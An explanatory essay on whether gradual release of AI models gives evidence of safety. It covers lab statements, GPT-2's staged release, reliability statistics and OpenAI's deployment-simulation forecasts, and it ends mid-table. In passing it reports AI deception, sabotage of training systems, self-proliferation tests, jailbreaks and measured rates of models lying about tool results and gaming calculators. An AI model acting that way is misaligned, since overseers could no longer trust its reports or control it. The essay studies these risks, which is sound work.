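# Iterative deployment as safety evidence in the reasoning of frontier AI labs

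## What the labs say gradual release achieves

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable AI systems and using what people learn from each one to prepare the next. OpenAI has defended it since 2023 as part of its safety work. Staged release is a similar practice in which a developer opens one system to more users, or publishes larger versions of it, in steps, with time between them to watch for harm.

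A lab that says releasing a model makes the next one safer could mean any of three things. The discovery claim is that real use reveals kinds of failure that testing before release misses. The assurance claim is that a record of use without serious harm is a reason to trust the system or its successor. The adaptation claim is that gradual release gives people and institutions time to understand AI and adjust to it.

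Discovery, assurance and adaptation need different evidence. Even a single unforeseen failure found in use gives some support for discovery. Assurance needs operating experience, meaning a record of how much people used a system, under what conditions and with what failures. Even if that record shows no failures, the amount of use it covers limits how much it can prove. Evidence of adaptation has to come from laws, employers and security teams rather than from the model.

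The labs do not draw this division themselves. They mostly state the discovery and adaptation claims. Readers tend to infer the assurance claim themselves, reasoning that the last few models did no great damage, so the next will probably be all right.

### OpenAI's argument in 2023

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay. The company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. As it builds more powerful systems, it wants to deploy them and gain experience operating them in the real world. It considers this the best way to bring AGI about because it thinks a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. A gradual transition, it argues, gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and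 write regulation. It also lets people work out what they want from AI while the stakes are relatively low.

OpenAI also argues that gradual release creates a feedback loop, which helps because AI is hard to plan for. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and the right decisions about bias, lost jobs and what AI systems may do depend on the path the technology takes. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers move in small steps, learn quickly and correct their mistakes. It adds that deploying weaker versions first reduces the number of "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

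The points about experience and the feedback loop are part of the discovery claim, and the point about a gradual transition is part of the adaptation claim. The point about avoiding a single chance to get things right draws on both. It also assumes that weak systems make mistakes similar enough to those of strong systems for practice on the weak ones to be useful, an assumption OpenAI did not state until 2025. OpenAI does not argue in the essay that a system's clean record makes its successor trustworthy. It wrote that it was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI.

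OpenAI also thought that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and it expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly. This is in tension with the idea of gradual change, because society would have the least time to adjust when it most needed it.

OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment. The downsides it named were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and a faster and less safe race between developers. It gave no measurement that would show the balance had shifted, though it did call for independent audits before new releases and for public standards on when to withdraw a model.

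Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) stated the discovery claim more plainly. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because no amount of testing predicts all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore released its systems to a steadily broadening group, through its own services and an interface for outside developers, so that it could see misuse and act on it.

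OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives evidence for this from GPT-3, which the company began opening to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI's early risk assessments had focused on influence operations, such as political disinformation, but the misuse it found in practice was much broader. It stopped hundreds of actors, some of whom were producing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because it thought long articles were the threat, but a pilot study then showed that the caps made little difference to policy violations. Staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

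That is decent support for the discovery claim, but OpenAI was reporting on itself and could count only the misuse it detected. The harms it describes also show up in the text of a request, and none was so large that the first instance was a disaster.

### The continuity premise

By March 2025 OpenAI had a theory to support its practice of gradual release. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the case on the assumption that AI capability grows in small enough steps for lessons from one system to hold for the next, which can be called the continuity premise. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

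If AI capabilities are going to jump suddenly, all a lab can do is practice for the jump by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. If capabilities grow continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Without the premise, the discovery claim still holds for the model people used, but nothing follows about the next model. OpenAI partly concedes this. It warns against assuming that current training methods produce well-behaved systems by default, and adds that insights from earlier models, or from other training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

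That caveat applied to the models OpenAI was releasing at the time. In the same post, OpenAI describes chain-of-thought models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, as a new paradigm that it wants to study by watching real-world use. By its own account, then, what it had learned from older chatbots was only suggestive for these models. The caveat weakens the assurance claim more than the discovery claim, because testers can use a failure found in an old model to decide where to look in a new one, but an absence of failures gives them no such lead.

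The 2025 post repeats the exit clause and adds detail about what OpenAI would do if a model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits. OpenAI would probably test the model in secure settings, and might restrict it to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies that the model had developed. OpenAI points to its Preparedness Framework for when this would happen. Under that policy, it evaluates models for dangerous capabilities before release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with iterative deployment for now, but thought it worked only if developers used it partly to find out when to stop.

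### GPT-2, the first test

OpenAI's example of "outsized caution" in the 2025 post is GPT-2, a language model it announced in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI gave no timetable for publishing the rest, but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in an update in May.

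| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Worked with four research organisations on risks, bias and detection |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model and a tool for detecting its text |

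OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions. According to the abstract of its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the time between releases was meant for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI at first labelled the three smaller versions as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, the adjustable values set during training.

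In May, OpenAI said it was tracking how easily people could get coherent text out of each size of GPT-2, how soon others would build the same thing, evidence of real-world use, and experts' inferences about uses it could not observe. In August, it reported a finding by Cornell University researchers that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI gave a more concrete stopping condition than any in the 2023 essay. It planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

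Neither event stopped the release. The full model came out on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported, and OpenAI published its findings with it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. On Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The company also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

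The credibility scores are a measurement of the continuity premise. OpenAI compared the next version with the one already public on one property and found little difference. Its remark about misuse is the closest it comes to the assurance claim in these documents, but the evidence for that remark was thin. Anyone could download the published versions and run them on their own machines, so OpenAI had no logs of how they were used. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

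Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of what it hasn't yet released. In 2022, Stability AI tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by first offering access to a hosted copy, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage helped handle the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI. In March 2025, after leaving the company, he accused it of rewriting this history, a dispute Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage's factual objection is that OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the episode was iterative deployment and not an alternative to it. He wrote that none of the caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

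The documents from 2019 mostly support his account. In February OpenAI justified its decision by the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and it expected such concerns to grow over time, as a gradualist would. OpenAI's account also has some support. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field on its way to AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own. Rehearsal was therefore a motive, but it makes sense whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually.

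Brundage's other complaint, which matters more for judging new releases, was that the passage set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting, and otherwise "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His complaint rests partly on how he read the passage's tone. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for overwhelming evidence.

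Still, the standard for caution in the GPT-2 passage is a system's "apparent power", and in February 2019 nobody knew how much harm the model could do. As Mowshowitz points out, the worries look silly now, but OpenAI released the model in steps to test whether they were silly while it could still stop. A lab that treats every unnecessary precaution as a mistake will take fewer precautions in future and skip some that it needs.

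OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but it does seem to have edited the text. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the company "didn't release" GPT-2, while the page now reads "initially didn't release". The added word makes clear that the release came later but doesn't change the argument. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that the new view fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to ask for evidence from someone other than OpenAI, though it doesn't make the view wrong.

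### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shares OpenAI's distrust of purely theoretical planning but, according to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), gets its evidence mostly from computational experiments, in which it trains and evaluates models. This requires the lab to have the most capable models, but not necessarily to release them. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of launching it publicly, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

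Anthropic is also less confident about continuity. It describes large models as qualitatively different from small ones, with sudden and unpredictable changes, and suspects that some problems will appear only once systems are clever enough to deceive people. It also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which safety is essentially unsolvable, "might look like optimistic scenarios up until very powerful AI systems are created". If so, a good safety record would be expected in either scenario and provides little evidence of which one is real.

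Google DeepMind's position is closer to OpenAI's and more exact. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will make no large jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort. They say a developer can tolerate surprises that are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense and each confined to a narrow capability, but not a model that goes from incapable to reliable at a task in a single jump.

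Within those bounds, Shah and colleagues consider iterative deployment particularly valuable for learning what current models can do, since users collectively are likely to find capabilities that the company missed. They do not extend this argument to harms that could significantly damage humanity, because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". For those harms, a developer has to extrapolate from trends and build defences in advance.

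DeepMind also makes no assumption about how much calendar time progress will take. AI that does AI research could multiply the research effort, so that many small steps fit into a short time. Progress would then still be continuous in DeepMind's sense, but legislators and employers would have almost no time to react. The claim that gradual release lets society adapt requires those steps to be spread over months and years, which DeepMind's version of the premise does not guarantee.

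### OpenAI's statements of 2026

In its April 2026 statement of principles, OpenAI still refers to its "long-held strategy of iterative deployment" and maintains that society has to contend with each successive level of capability. The adaptation it describes is more demanding than before, and now includes the rapid use of new models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, as well as society-wide defences against engineered pathogens.

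Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, is gloomier in *An Alien Mind*. He expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023. This is consistent with the continuity premise, since a large change over several years can consist of many small releases. But he also worries that no one is prepared for the consequences, even after more than three years of a policy meant to prepare people. He writes that confidence in safety has to constrain the scaling of AI systems. He looks mainly to methods of monitoring how models reason to provide that confidence, and does not appeal to a record of harmless use.

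In late September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's risk management as a sequence that runs from sandboxed research, through closely monitored use inside the company, to external deployment. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal would limit the systems themselves, whereas the exit clause of 2023 covered only plans for deployment.

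## Calculating what a record of use can show

One observed failure proves that a system can fail in that way, but no number of successes can rule that failure out. The assurance claim needs enough successes to show that the failure is rare. That takes a great many, and simple arithmetic gives the number.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every conversation, and that a failure in one conversation makes a failure in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through one conversation without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p at which so clean a record would be a 5% fluke:

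(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to believe before the trials.

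Suppose a chatbot has held a million conversations with no serious failure. The rule puts its failure rate below 3 in a million. Over the next billion conversations, a rate of 3 in a million would produce 3,000 serious failures. The true number could also be zero, and the developer cannot tell from the record.

Now suppose the chatbot has a fault that shows up once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in the first million is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The developer would probably miss it, and should then expect about 100 cases in the next billion conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people use real systems so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

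These calculations assume that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers recognise only one in ten, a clean record puts an upper bound only on the rate of recognised failures, and the true rate could be ten times that bound.

| Conversations with no recognised failure | Highest plausible failure rate, if reviewers catch everything | Failures at that rate in the next billion conversations | The same, if reviewers catch one in ten |
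|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 million | 3 per 100 million | 30 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 | 30 |

To make this correction, a developer has to know what share of failures its reviewers catch, and that share will differ between kinds of failure. Reviewers can spot an insult in a transcript more easily than a subtly wrong answer that leads to harm weeks later. If reviewers catch none of the failures of a certain kind, the record puts no upper limit on how often that kind occurs. OpenAI also reports a detection floor for deployment simulation, its method of replaying past conversations through an unreleased model.

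Records can also be too vague about how a system failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a hazard, but a log may record only that it failed. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot's log has the same weakness if it counts needless refusals and dangerous answers together.

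### Why rare failures take so long to rule out

Engineers who build aircraft and cars faced this problem long before AI labs did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail about once every ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure on one copy would take 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

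Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether developers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement, a process similar to the feedback loop OpenAI describes. They fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six repairs. On that curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

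*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows so much. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove those early and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A lab that finds and fixes many problems soon after a release is therefore learning a lot about common failures, but it can't assume that the rare ones are disappearing as quickly.

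The best-known such calculation concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

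Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, at 77 and 190 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without any would be enough to show that a car doesn't have them too often. That distance would still be too short to show whether the car kills too often. AI labs face a similar limit when they cite a good record on offensive or inaccurate answers in a discussion of catastrophic risk.

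### What prior evidence adds

Someone deciding whether to expand a release wants to know how likely the next stretch of use is to go well. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's beliefs and revise them as evidence arrives. Their observer begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally credible. After a time t₀ without failure, the observer's belief about λ follows the curve t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging that chance over the curve gives

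t₀ / (t₀ + t)

With so little prior knowledge, a failure-free period gives only even odds of another one as long (t = t₀). In the chatbot illustration, a million clean conversations would give even odds of a second clean million and about a one in a thousand chance of a clean billion.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is quite so ignorant, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand for a short test to be convincing. In their example, the software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of reaching a million. In one version of the calculation, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test added little to the final confidence.

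That is only a fault if the prior belief has no good basis. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) combine sound prior evidence with a record of use through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and people rarely have grounds for so much detail. When the record contains no failures, the details they invent can determine the result. The conservative method needs much less, such as 90% confidence that a car meets a stated safety goal. Of all the detailed beliefs that fit this statement, it uses the set that gives the least favourable result.

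Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question, with a goal of making cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. The difference comes from their starting odds. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the miles without a death only have to roughly double the odds. The second starts at 1 to 9, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 171.

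The method cannot justify a claim stronger than the goal named at the start, no matter how many miles are driven without a failure. Once failures occur, it also requires far more driving than standard statistics do. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting the same claim took 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

AI developers would have difficulty justifying the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that carmakers could do so by adding a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and verifying it with conventional methods. They note that nobody can yet prove a machine-learning system correct in this way. A language model developer's evaluations and safeguards provide some evidence of safety, but turning them into a defensible probability that a model will not cause a catastrophe is much harder than verifying a system that stops a car.

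Good prior evidence makes a respectable case for staged release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes such a case for a new type of aircraft. At the outset, regulators need only have confidence in a small fleet for about six months, rather than confidence that the type will never fail in its lifetime. They can then use those six months to justify a larger fleet for the next six. Salako and Muhammad describe later work that applies this "confidence bootstrapping" to self-driving cars.

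How well iterative deployment works as evidence depends on the size of each step. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer without prior evidence who has seen a clean record has a 91% chance of seeing a clean next step if that step adds a tenth of the use already recorded, but only a 9% chance if it adds ten times the use already recorded. A lab that goes from a small trial to tens of millions of users is taking the larger kind of step, so its confidence has to come almost entirely from other evidence.

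### What counts as a trial for an AI model

These methods suit chatbots better than aircraft when the failures are common, visible and confined to one conversation. If reviewers missed nothing, a service with a billion conversations a day could show after three days without such a failure that its failure rate was below one in a billion. Its users would be exposed to the risk during those three days.

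Catastrophes are harder to assess from a record of use because the relevant count may be the number of models released, not the number of conversations. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development method by its past products. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten releases without a catastrophe would give 11/12, or an 8% chance of a catastrophe with the next model. The 95% upper limit is 26%, using the exact equation because 3/n is less accurate with so few trials. Few people would put the danger of a new chatbot anywhere near that high, but they would need more than the ten releases to justify a lower estimate.

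Conversations with the same model are also not independent, because every copy has the same weights and so the same faults. If a certain date or a change in the news could trigger a fault, a billion conversations held before the trigger are closer to a single trial. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one hidden factor decides every attempt in a series. A task with two difficult stages is then no harder to complete than a task with one, so multiplying the probabilities of the stages greatly underestimates the risk.

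Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the unit of counting, even without a hidden factor. They reanalysed a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models tried a four-stage task related to self-proliferation, an AI's ability to set itself up and acquire resources on its own. The models failed all ten attempts at each stage. From these 40 failures, the researchers calculated how many attempts an AI could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the AI back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Agents that save their work and try again are closer to the second case.

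Attackers break the assumption of a constant failure rate because they look for inputs that make a model fail and share what they find. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, but calls this only a first approximation that leaves out adaptive and adversarial behaviour. A year of ordinary use is therefore very weak evidence of how often a model will fail in the week after someone publishes a new jailbreak.

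Even without attackers, the conditions of use change. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to satisfy their first assessor, and then moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe there, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than its first approval required. More driving in the old city may help only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with 200 clean trials in the new setting. Raising the number of clean trials in the old setting from zero to 1,000 lifted confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levelled off because of the remaining doubt about whether the old evidence applied.

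For some behaviours, there has been no relevant use. A chatbot that has never had access to a lab's training systems has had no chance to sabotage them, so for sabotage n is zero and the rule of three gives no upper limit. This is one reason safety standards let a component count as proven in use only if its past and future use meet certain conditions.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Researchers have begun to look for methods that get more information from each test than a pass or a fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers to a given query often enough to study, and then corrects mathematically for the change. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers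 would show only that the probability was below about 6 in 1,000.

That method deals with one query at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result across many more queries than they had tested. They started from the fact that a model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply if someone repeats it often enough. The share of harmful answers is the query's elicitation probability, which can be measured even when it is very small.

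The team, most of them at Anthropic, estimated this probability p for each query in a test set and converted it into a score, −log(−log p). They took the ten highest scores and plotted each against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line. The team extended the line to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

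To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in that part of the study, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but a smaller test on full answers also went well.

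A developer deciding which weakness to fix first can tolerate a tenfold error, but such an error is harder to accept if a single failure would be a disaster. The forecasts also depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution, and on attackers not adapting to the model. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and they tested factors of 1,000 at most.

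Jones and colleagues had to know which behaviour they were looking for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They adapted a 1953 method for estimating how many animals belong to undiscovered species, based on the idea that if new species keep turning up, there are probably more to come. Their version gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and a developer can check that limit after every session and stop testing when it is low enough.

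Li and colleagues tried their method on recordings of real coding agents, sorted into 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%. Replacing most of the careful checking with a cheaper, less accurate labeller reduced the number of careful checks to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. These figures give some support to the discovery claim, since thousands of sessions of realistic use can still leave a fair chance of a new kind of failure. They also depend on the tasks staying the same or changing in a known way. Li and colleagues point out that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one session to the next, past sessions would provide no information about future ones.

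## Judging whether evidence from one model applies to the next

When a lab replaces its model, the chance of failure changes by an amount nobody knows in advance. Engineers have a similar problem when they want to build an existing component into a new safety system, and they have written rules for when its past use counts as evidence. The best known are in IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. These rules let an assessor accept a component as "proven in use" based on its documented operating experience, even though it wasn't developed to the standard.

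### What proven in use requires

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on critical software, lists four requirements for the statistics behind such a claim. The software must be exactly the same version throughout, its past conditions of use must match the planned ones, every failure must have been detected, and the software must have run for long enough. The chapter concludes that the first two requirements exclude most software. The standard itself is more lenient about use. IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* requires only that the old conditions be "sufficiently close" to the new ones, provided that analysis and testing make up for any difference.

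A lab that releases a new model every few months fails the version condition. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, hold that even fixing a bug usually makes a component count as a different one, and a new model differs from its predecessor by far more than a bug fix.

The conditions of use change too. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996 with software that had worked on Ariane 4. Its engineers had cut back on testing because of that record, but Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, which crashed the computers. Users can also change the conditions while the machine stays the same, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds,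 and operators needed practice before they could type that fast. People also get better at using chatbots, including those who want to get round the safeguards.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls for a formal system that records failures and separates dangerous ones from safe ones. A lab can do this only for the kinds of failure its reviewers can recognise.

Only the demand for enough operating time is easy for a lab to meet. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the requirement for the lowest of the standard's four safety levels as less than one failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without failure. A chatbot that a million people use for an hour a day would run for more than that many hours on its first day. But the standard itself, the IEC's *Functional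 safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), allows proven-in-use claims for existing software only at the two lower levels, so even a long record without failures is not enough to get software accepted for the functions where failure matters most.

### How much an old record is worth

A record that fails these conditions can still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* criticises the habit of either accepting old evidence in full or throwing it away. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that a self-driving car will be at least as safe in summer as in winter can use 1,000 failure-free winter trials in place of about 120 summer trials. The car stays the same in that example, but a new AI model is a change of system and usually a change of use as well.

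Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, deal with a change of system. They assume that the assessor knows the old system's probability p of failing on each use, and has some confidence c that the new system is no worse. Before anyone tests the new system, its expected probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − p) × c

If c is 90% and p is tiny, the limit is about 10%. The remaining 10% of the assessor's belief covers the possibility that the new system is worse. The old record doesn't limit how much worse, so the calculation assumes that it fails every time. A few tests would rule out anything that bad, so the 10% is not a forecast. The formula is still useful because it shows that more confidence in a successor has to come from raising c. A longer clean record only lowers p, so after another billion harmless conversations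 with the old model, the limit would still be about 10%.

Even when a new system is certain to be better than the old one, the old record is not a safe starting point. Littlewood and colleagues found that an assessor who starts from the old system's likely failure rates and then adds clean tests of the new system will be too optimistic. Suppose the old system might have had a fault that appeared on every use, and its developers have reduced that fault to one use in 20. Ten clean tests would have ruled out the original fault, but ten tests would miss the reduced one about 60% of the time. Safety training that makes misbehaviour rarer without removing it would likewise improve the model but make a short clean record less informative.

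### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A lab can avoid part of this problem by running the new model on the old model's conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a test of this method at OpenAI and provides the most direct evidence available on whether lessons from one model apply to the next.

The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. It deletes everything after each message, including the old model's answer, and the unreleased model writes its own answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet, and a grader, another AI model, checks each answer against a fixed list of known kinds. The forecast is the share of answers the grader marks. After release, the team runs the same grader on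 real conversations and compares the result with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The list had 20 categories, from hate and disallowed sexual content to lying about the results of a tool. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March, before release, and revised them on 20 April after improving the method. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day. After seeing the outcomes, it found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made its own method look worse by comparison.

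The sample left out business customers, outside developers' applications, temporary chats and anyone who had opted out of having their data used, so it probably missed some of the people most intent on misuse.

Deployment simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Half of the existing tests' misses were on extremism, where they had recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in the forecast rates, so a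 true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied much more than the median suggests:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
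| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

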